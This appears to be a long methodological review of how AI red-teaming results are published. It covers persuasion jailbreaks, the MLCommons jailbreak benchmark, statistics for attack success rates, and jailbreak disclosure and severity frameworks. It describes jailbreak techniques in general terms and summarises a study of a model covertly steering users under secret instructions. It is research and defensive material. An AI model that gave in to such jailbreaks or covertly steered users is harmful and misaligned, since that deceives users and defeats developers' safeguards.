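Meincke and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller than before partly because the insult had been an easier request. Their earlier data don't support this. With the control prompts, GPT-4o mini complied less often with requests for an insult (28.1%) than with requests for lidocaine instructions (38.5%).

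The public summary of the newer study shows an example prompt for each principle, but it mostly replaces the synthesis instructions with short notes in brackets. As the requests became more harmful, the team cut the replies and kept the prompts. This is a sensible way to withhold the dangerous content, but it still gives readers persuasive wording that worked at least some of the time on recent models from three companies.

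The team also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that there was room to measure an effect. This excluded requests that the models always refuse, which probably include the most dangerous ones. Tests with milder requests can show that persuasion affects a model, and they let researchers publish complete replies. To learn whether persuasion works on the most serious requests, researchers have to test those requests and then decide what to withhold.

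### Exact prompts for a hidden objective

*Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) also used harmless stand-ins. It presents 25 fictional choices, such as one between two language courses, in which each option is better on one feature and the user cares equally about both features. The system has secret instructions to steer the user towards one option and is allowed to hide this aim, invent drawbacks and apply pressure.

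Li compared two set-ups, both using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. In the direct version, a single model call receives the secret instructions and answers the user. In the mediated version, one call turns the instructions into a motive, a second rewrites the motive to remove deceptive tactics, and a third advises the user without access to the original instructions.

| Final advice (250 replies per version) | Direct | Mediated |
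|---|---|---|
| Recommended the secretly favoured option | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| Recommended the other option | 30.4% | 6.4% |
| Made no overall choice | 54.8% | 67.6% |

Li's main measure is the first row minus the second. It was −15.6 percentage points for the direct version and 19.6 for the mediated one, a difference of 35.2 points (95% interval 25.6 to 44.8). Most of the change came from fewer recommendations against the favoured option. The model may have treated the crude instructions in the direct version as untrustworthy, but Li didn't test this explanation.

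Li takes a middle position on publication. Li says a responsible release should prioritise the test design, aggregate traces, the coding rubric (the rules for classifying replies) and defences. But the replication materials should also include the exact prompts needed to verify the study's claim and a statement that covert commercial, political, medical or financial steering is unacceptable. The paper includes the prompts in an appendix and one worked example in full.

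The case for including the prompts is strong here because the result depends on their wording. The two versions differ in their instructions, the number of model calls and what each call can see. A reader who suspects that the direct instructions failed because they were so blatant can't check this from aggregate results, and would need to read the instructions and try a subtler version.

Li's records also show why a rubric and totals may not be enough. Two rounds of coding agreed on 933 of 1,000 replies, and a third round settled the rest. But the archive doesn't contain the prompts or model settings for the first and third rounds, and Li can't establish that the coders didn't know which version had produced each reply. Li recommends that people who don't have that information recode the replies.

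The statement about unacceptable uses can't stop anyone from replacing a fictional course with a real product. The risk from these prompts still seems low, because they led to the favoured recommendation in only about a quarter of replies, and a company that already controls an assistant's instructions has simpler ways to bias it.

### Persuading people and persuading models

Guo and colleagues withheld the only attack material in these studies that was designed mainly to write messages for people. There are good reasons to treat such material differently. A reader persuaded of a false medical claim may act on it straight away, whereas the harm from persuading a chatbot to break a rule depends on what the reply contains and what the user does with it. A developer can also retrain a chatbot or add a filter, but has no comparable way to protect every reader.

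Persuasion is also much harder to measure in people than in models. Researchers can run thousands of conversations with a model and start each one afresh. For their human experiment, Guo and colleagues needed ethics approval and informed consent, and afterwards they told participants which claims were false. These protections are necessary, but they leave researchers with less evidence about people, who are the audience that matters most.

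Results from models are a poor substitute for results from people. The full briefing widened GPT-4o mini's gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points, over five times as much as it did for people. The playbook's 0.26-point advantage was measured only on simulated readers, so it is weak evidence of how many people the withheld prompts would deceive. The effect on people could be larger or smaller.

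The techniques that work on people may also differ from those that work on the fact-checking classifier. Vague wording worked well against the classifier because it removed details that the evidence could contradict. It may not make a false claim more convincing to people, who might prefer specific dates and names. Emotionally loaded language might work better on people than it did on the classifier, but Leite and colleagues didn't test this.

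The distinction between audiences also becomes less clear once someone uses the material. A false claim that gets past an automated fact-checker can then mislead people. Li's prompts make a model steer a user, though the study involved no real users. If a human audience were enough reason to withhold a prompt, some of the material in both studies would need restrictions too.

An attacker may not need any of these prompts to write propaganda. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether newer models would try to persuade users of harmful positions. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak. The withheld prompts may therefore give an attacker little additional help. In the playbook study, simulated readers rated even the most believable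 generated claims lower than fact-checked claims that had circulated about the same events (average 3.13).

### Scale and harmful output

A prompt is more dangerous if it works reliably or can produce a lot of text. Judged by that alone, the published material looks more dangerous than the withheld material. The FEVER and FEVEROUS tests contain 14,055 claims, so rewriting each with 15 techniques would produce about 211,000 rewrites, roughly half of them false. That is about 50 times as many false claims as Guo and colleagues withheld, and the code for writing them is public. The commitment prompts in *Call Me A Jerk* worked in all 2,000 conversations that used them, and the paper prints them too.

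Quantity matters less when the output is useless to an attacker. Most people have no reason to spread 15 versions of an obscure false statement based on Wikipedia. The 2,000 claims in the playbook study concern recent events and would be ready to post. The fact-checking attack could also rewrite claims like these, but its user would have to supply them.

Harmful output therefore explains more of the decisions than scale does. It fits the choice to withhold the 2,000 claims, the cuts to the synthesis instructions and Li's use of fictional products. It doesn't explain why Guo and colleagues plan to publish the 240 false claims from their main experiments, since GPT-4o wrote those about real events too. The better reason for treating the two sets differently is their research value. Other researchers need the text of the 240 claims to check the results from human raters, whereas only simulated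 readers rated the 2,000.

Harmful output also does not justify withholding the briefings, which mainly describe strategies the paper already lists. Guo and colleagues could publish them and keep the generation scripts and the 2,000 claims available on request. If the model ratings they plan to deposit cover those claims, other researchers could recalculate the playbook's 0.26-point advantage without reading them. Those researchers would still need to read some of the claims to tell whether the playbook made the writing more persuasive or simply led GPT-4o to invent more plausible events. A small sample, with a correction beside each claim, would let them check this without giving anyone a large set of falsehoods to post.

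## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and the case for aggregate tables

Each team described so far decided what to publish by its own standards. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared AI benchmarks, has written general rules for these decisions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and applied them to a test of eight models. They published tables of results and withheld all the attack prompts.

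### What the benchmark found

The team sent eight open-weight models 264 plain harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. They then rewrote the requests using 12 known single-message attacks and sent the new versions too. They later dropped one attack from the results because of a fault in the automated judge.

A group of language models judged each reply, scoring it from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimisation measures whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that would help someone carry out the behaviour. In nine categories, a reply was rated as unsafe if it scored 2 on either scale. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counted.

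The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. It was widest for violent crimes, where unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons, where they rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while the rate for attacks that encoded or slightly altered the request was mostly 12% to 15%.

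The overall gap averages over two very different groups of models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of their replies. Maple and colleagues say their results can't separate these explanations. An outside reader with the replies could probably rule some of them out.

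### The release rules

The rules reject complete openness as a default. Authors may publish aggregate results, system versions, broad attack categories, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. They should withhold exact prompts, reusable templates, code, detailed settings and the procedures for rewriting requests. For each release, they should consider how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other systems, how easily someone could exploit it at scale, and whether developers can patch it.

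Maple and colleagues treated every publication as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, even if typical use would be much less harmful. They published an overall grade and resilience gap for each model, but pooled the results for each category of harm and each type of attack across all eight. This was more open than version 0.5, released in October 2025, which did not name the models. MLCommons (2026) also published the system for classifying attacks in a separate release in February.

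The team withheld each model's results by category because a member organisation had argued that such sensitive figures should appear only with margins of error. Version 1.0 couldn't meet that condition because the judge made too many mistakes and each model received only 24 plain requests per category. Even if a model answered all 24 safely, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true unsafe rate would be nearly 12%.

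Some of the most serious harms can warrant more detailed reporting. Child-safety experts told the team that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and the team expects to do so in a later version. It expects to keep the results for indiscriminate weapons pooled.

### Applying the criteria to a prompt and a trace

Suppose a tool writes 20 versions of a persuasive message before a commercial chatbot produces a phishing email. The researchers could publish only the final prompt, or they could publish the full trace, with all 20 versions, the chatbot's replies and the scores.

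| Criterion | Final prompt | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Depends on the worst request the same wording could carry, which may be worse than phishing | The same, plus a phishing email ready to send |
| Transferability | Low if tests show that it fails on other models | Probably higher, since an earlier version may work on another model |
| Scalability | High if users can replace the request and send it repeatedly | A little higher, since it also offers variations; a large collection could train an attacker |
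| Patchability | The chatbot's developer can block the wording | Blocking the final wording leaves 19 other versions to adapt |

The authors could reasonably publish the prompt once the developer has blocked it, as long as it doesn't work on other models or for more dangerous requests. The trace would need more editing, such as removing the email and describing the earlier versions in general terms. If the target had only been persuaded to answer a trivia question incorrectly, as in Cai's benchmark, the severity would be so low that the other criteria would hardly matter.

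The rules include no method for weighing the criteria against each other, so two careful teams could reach different decisions about the same prompt. The criteria also concern only harm, so an author could apply all four without asking whether readers need the material to check the result. Maple and colleagues address that need separately, through controlled access.

### Why a table may be enough

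The published percentages and the size of the test imply that the eight models gave about 23,200 replies to attack prompts and the judge rated about 4,330 of them unsafe. Some of these replies concerned weapons or child sexual exploitation. To release the full record publicly, someone would have to review every reply, and one mistake could put dangerous material online permanently. A table avoids this work and gives attackers no text to copy. That matters especially for downloadable models like these, which developers can't recall.

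Withholding the prompts also keeps developers from training on them, so the test stays useful for longer. Withholding the judge keeps them from tuning a model's replies to get past it. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a review that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. Scale AI publishes about 500 of the roughly 1,010 adversarial prompts in *Fortress*, its test of national-security risks, and keeps others private to prevent contamination. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on similar private ones, its developer may have trained it on them.

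Most readers don't need the prompts. A company choosing a chatbot wants to know how often each one fails, and it would not read thousands of replies to find out. Authors can also start with a table and publish more later, when models have changed or a developer has fixed the weakness, but they cannot take back prompts they have already published.

Tables can still help attackers, as the heat map of persuasion techniques did, and so can a ranking of models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced the results of 1,500 attacks on each of four named models. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A universal jailbreak was one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Attackers now know which models to try first, but buyers have the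 same information, and the developers of Grok and Gemini have a strong reason to improve. MLCommons reduces this risk by not showing which type of attack works best on which model.

### What 60 successes in 200 trials can mean

The main drawback of publishing only a total is that readers can't tell how much evidence it represents. Suppose a table reports 60 successes in 200 trials. The attack success rate is 30%, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict another.

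Now suppose the attacker produced the 200 prompts from ten templates, 20 from each. If one prompt from a template succeeds, the others from that template are probably more likely than average to succeed, because they share most of their wording. The within-template correlation measures how similar their outcomes are. It is 0 when sharing a template makes no difference and 1 when all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together.

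Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent trials. For templates of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the within-template correlation. With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 trials then provide about as much information as 200 ÷ 6.7, or 30, independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the margin grows by the square root of the design effect. Here that is about 2.6, so the 6-point margin becomes about 16 points. A range of 24% to 36% becomes 14% to 46%.

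All three of the following invented results would appear in the table as 60 successes out of 200.

| Successes from each of the ten templates, out of 20 | Approximate correlation | Effective sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from every template | 0 | 200 | 6 points |
| 16, 14, 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 16 points |
| 20 from three templates and 0 from seven | 1 | 10 | 28 points |

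A reader can calculate the margin from the ten counts in the second row without knowing the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of grouped results. When the groups are of equal size, the first step is to square each template's difference from the average of 6 and add up the squares, which gives 264. The square root of 264, divided by the 200 trials, is a standard error of about 8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the same 16-point margin.

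Even a margin of 16 points is probably too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that these methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are only a few groups, and here there are ten. A simple correction, replacing 1.96 with the *t*-distribution value for ten groups, 2.26, widens the margin to about 18 points. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

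The correlation in the example is realistic, though the best real comparison comes from outside red teaming. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that grouping by prompt had almost no effect in comparisons from Arena, where people rate chatbot replies, because users rarely repeated a prompt. Authors therefore have to measure the correlation in their own data.

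MLCommons bases its attack results for each category on about 2,112 replies, but these come from only 24 original requests, with 88 replies to versions of each. For indiscriminate weapons, the usual margin of error, which treats the replies as independent, would be 1.6 points. If replies to versions of the same request had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would be about 5 points. Results under attack range only from 14.78% to 22.66% across the 11 categories, so much of their ranking could be due to chance.

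### What a useful table contains

Authors can fix many of these problems by adding a few columns and explaining what each number counts, without publishing any attack text.

A rate needs a number of successes, a number of trials, and a definition of a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2's documentation, where Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would see. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

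The unit being counted is especially important for persuasion tools that revise their messages. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because each message depends on the previous replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study that ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 models in more than 1,400 conversations. Divided equally, that is about 465 attacks or 93 conversations per model. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if attacks are counted and about 10 if conversations are. Cisco published approximate intervals for each model, which is better than most, but readers need to know which unit they are based on.

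Extra attempts can make an ordinary request look as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests published by another team to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, also after about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that repetition accounted for much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

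The author should give the model's version and date, for reasons already shown by Cai's use of an unnamed version of DeepSeek-Chat. Open-weight models are easier to identify, but the author should still name the exact copy and the settings. For example, one model in the MLCommons test was a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which may not behave exactly like the original.

**Judge error.** A judge can miss unsafe replies and can flag safe ones. If *a* is the true share of unsafe replies, the share the judge reports will on average be

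(share of unsafe replies it catches × a) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − a)).

When Maple and colleagues compared the MLCommons judge with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it should have reported at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, even if all of them were safe, but it reported 18.65%. Correcting that figure for the judge's errors gives a true unsafe rate of minus 42%, which is impossible.

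The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the main test than on the human-labelled replies. A likely reason is that the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Whatever the reason, readers can't use the published error rates to correct the published total.

Using a single pair of error rates for every model can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each produce unsafe replies half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured rates of unsafe replies are 46% for one and 60% for the other. A useful table needs separate error rates for each model and, if possible, each type of attack.

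Authors can report counts per template by labeling the templates A to J and listing the successes for each one. An attacker would learn that some templates worked much better than others but not what they contained. The labels should not reveal the technique, or the table would show which techniques work, as the heat map does. For a benchmark such as MLCommons, the equivalent would be counts for each of the 264 original requests.

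Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on language-model safety tests and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates further. In their own experiments, small changes to the prompts significantly changed the rates. An uncertainty interval for an attack success rate should allow for related prompts, and authors should state whether it includes judge error.

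A result of zero also needs context. Kaur calculates that no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%. A weak attack would also produce a zero against an unsafe model, so authors should include a model on which the attack is known to work. FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are informative because the same methods found hundreds of jailbreaks for the other two models.

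Maple and colleagues provide only some of this in version 1.0, even though their rules allow authors to publish all of it.

| Entry | What the MLCommons paper provides |
|---|---|
| Denominators | None in the results table, though the baseline figures can be recovered: 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 of 192 |
| Attempts per item | One message per conversation, with no follow-up |
| Model version and date | The names of all eight models; the run dates stay in the team's records |
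| Judge error | Two overall rates, with no breakdown by model or attack |
| Counts per original request | None |
| Intervals | None for the unsafe-reply rates |

### Letting a few outsiders check the record

Even a complete table can't show whether the requests were harmful or whether the attack code worked correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined the content of the 160 published requests. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in that category, answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and answering two clearly would not. They could check this because the plain requests were public. Other authors could often publish plain requests too, while keeping the persuasive versions private.

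Gated release can extend this kind of scrutiny to more dangerous material. MLCommons reserves its prompts, replies, human labels and scores for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, Maple and colleagues mention only one review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code. That could catch programming errors, but it doesn't test the judge's verdicts, and a member is less independent than an outside auditor. Independence matters because one author works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight models come from Google.

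An error in the benchmark shows why outsiders need access. The team meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, since prompts developed with a model may work unusually well on it. After running the tests, they discovered that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also a target. They kept both the attack and the model, disclosed the mistake and calculated that it would not change the model's grade. Outside readers could not have found the overlap from the published tables because the team keeps the attacks' identities secret.

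Gated release can be too strict or too loose. Authors who don't say who qualifies can turn away critics without explanation. Gates can also weaken quickly. Access to the persuasion dataset from Zeng and colleagues went from individual applications to a simple click-through licence within a year. Authors should publish their criteria, a deadline for decisions, and how many people applied and how many were accepted.

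Independent re-scoring needs less access because an outside reviewer can rate a sample using only the replies, the original requests and the scoring rules, without the attack prompts. The reviewer should choose the sample at random so that the authors can't select the clearest cases. Estimating a false-alarm rate near 38% to within about 5 points would require checking roughly 360 safe replies, or more if many came from the same request.

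People should do at least some of this work. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model. Running the original judge again would therefore mostly repeat its mistakes. People labelled 859 replies for MLCommons, but these came from only 15 original requests. Nine people rated the first 40 replies, and one person rated the rest. Having a second person rate even a few hundred replies would be a useful check.

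Re-scoring can correct a poor judge's scores, but it can't show whether the authors used faulty attacks or left out a run that went badly. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for part of their analysis because the saved records weren't detailed enough. Authors who intend to rely on later review have to save every attempt from the start.

### Proving later which prompts the authors used

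Authors can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash.

Before the test, the authors would put all the prompts in one private file and publish its hash with a date. If someone later questioned the results, they could show the file to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the prompts had not changed since that date. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions for a similar purpose but don't print a hash.

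A hash hides a prompt only if nobody can guess the text. MLCommons chose its 264 requests from a public set of about 12,000. If it published a separate hash for each request, anyone could hash all 12,000 and find the matches in seconds. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to each prompt before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the audit.

Maple and colleagues replaced attack prompts that were invalid or incomplete, so a hash made at the start of the study would no longer match the final set. Authors can publish a second hash after any changes, along with the number of prompts replaced and the reason. Without the first hash, they could quietly replace prompts that gave unwelcome results. They also have to preserve the file exactly, because even a different line ending will change its hash.

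A matching hash doesn't prove that the authors sent those prompts to the model or scored the replies correctly. They could also have hashed several sets and revealed only the one that gave the best results. An auditor would need to see every hash the authors had published and then send a sample of the prompts to the same model. The success rate should be similar if the model is open-weight and the settings were saved. If a hosted model has since changed, the auditor may have to rely on the authors' logs alone, unless the developer kept its own record of the test.

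## Reporting a jailbreak to developers in 2026

The MLCommons rules ask authors to consider, before they publish a weakness, whether developers can patch it. Developers have to hear about a jailbreak to patch it, but in 2026 few of them had a clear way to receive reports. In June, a leading model went offline because of a dispute over one jailbreak. The dispute also led Anthropic to open a public reporting programme and start drafting a severity scale with other companies.

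### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. In its first statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic said the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the national security concern. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos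 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

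Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the jailbreak as minor. Its comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the same prompts might have got more out of Fable 5 on a harder task. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't describe the tests behind that claim. It also doesn't explain how the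 government got the report or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

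Permission to tell other developers is especially useful for persuasion prompts, which may work on several companies' models. Anthropic's programme is weaker on timing, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline, whereas Project Zero's 90+30 rule gave researchers a publication date that the vendor could not move. If Anthropic can keep asking for more time, researchers will have the same problem Project Zero had before it adopted deadlines. Anthropic already sets deadlines for software flaws and could set them for jailbreaks too.

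The programme is also narrow. In a July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or phishing messages that deliver malware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
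- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers block much of this as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it works only on requests in the safety margin, and puts the Amazon technique in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

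These classifiers don't cover fraud and social engineering that don't involve malware, although Anthropic says other classifiers block some of the excluded topics. Many persuasion studies use such requests. Of the five objectives in ADVERSA, the two involving malicious code would probably qualify as cyber jailbreaks. The phishing email might qualify only if it delivered malware. The fake academic abstract would not qualify, nor would a prompt that made a model assert a false fact, as in Cai's benchmark.

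### How Anthropic's draft scores severity

The same post contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

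Reviewers score a jailbreak on four scales. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, which is the marginal uplift discussed earlier. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Reviewers score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

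Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw that month, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

Adding the scores can make very different jailbreaks look equally serious. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other scales has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might reveal a single devastating flaw through a technique that took months to develop, while the second might give many people a little help. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the final level. Anthropic's reasons for doing so include severe individual outputs, a long expected time to fix the jailbreak, and greater danger when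 it is combined with another.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, released version 1.0 of its own framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

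The Forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain again counts most. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

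| What reviewers score | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | 0: none, and scoring stops. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: no better than existing models or tools. 3: close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Range of uses | 0: one vulnerability. Higher: more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
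| Ease of use | Low: skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: an expert has to steer the model. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of finding | 0: needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Top score: already public, or nearly so | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

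The Forum stresses that a zero means developers can handle a jailbreak through their usual policies, not that they can ignore it. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service, so the jailbreak helps them only if the result is better than what they could buy.

Neither scale accounts for the number of companies whose models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier framework from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, treats that number as a basic part of severity. Omitting it makes some sense if each developer is rating the risk from its own model, but a body that coordinates repairs across the industry would need to know how many companies had to act.

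### How publication and rival models change a score

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the top score once it is public. This formalizes the usual argument for withholding a prompt. However, a jailbreak that offers no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even after publication.

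A CJS-0 rating is a risky basis for publishing a persuasion template, because someone could put a more dangerous request into the same wording. The rating would be good evidence of safety only if the researcher had already tried the template with such requests.

A jailbreak's score can also fall when the developer has fixed nothing. Both frameworks rate a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, including other AI models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model adds less to what attackers can do, and its rating drops. The lower rating accurately reflects marginal uplift, but a developer could use it to justify leaving its own weakness in place, just as publishers of attack collections can justify publication by pointing to earlier collections.

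Weakly protected alternatives exist. For the July leaderboard, FAR.AI researchers started from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They spent over $14,200 on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding one, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. A shared severity scale would let outsiders test his point by scoring the Gemini jailbreaks, but both draft scales cover only cyber jailbreaks.

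Reviewers need more than the successful prompt to score a jailbreak. To judge how easy it is to use, they need to know how many attempts failed and how much skill the researcher needed. They also need a list of the tasks the researcher tried so they can judge the jailbreak's range. A private report should therefore include the full attack trace, even if the researcher never publishes it. Tools that record every exchange make such a report easy to produce.

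### Secrecy in the biological and chemical programmes

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay researchers for the flaws they report. Researchers have to apply, and those who are accepted must sign an NDA. The companies then grade each submission against criteria that the researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the secrecy terms as they stood in August 2026:

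| Company | Terms | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." | The attack, the model's replies, the results and the researcher's correspondence with the company |
| Anthropic | No disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent" | Every jailbreak, including those the company has already fixed |

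There is a strong case for some secrecy. If a researcher published a working jailbreak before the developer fixed it, someone could use it to get weapons information, and they would still have that information after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they think the terms do more to protect the companies' reputations than the public. Anthropic's phrase "even resolved ones" is good evidence for their view, because a jailbreak is much less dangerous once fixed, and a general account of it without the prompt or the model's reply would be even less dangerous.

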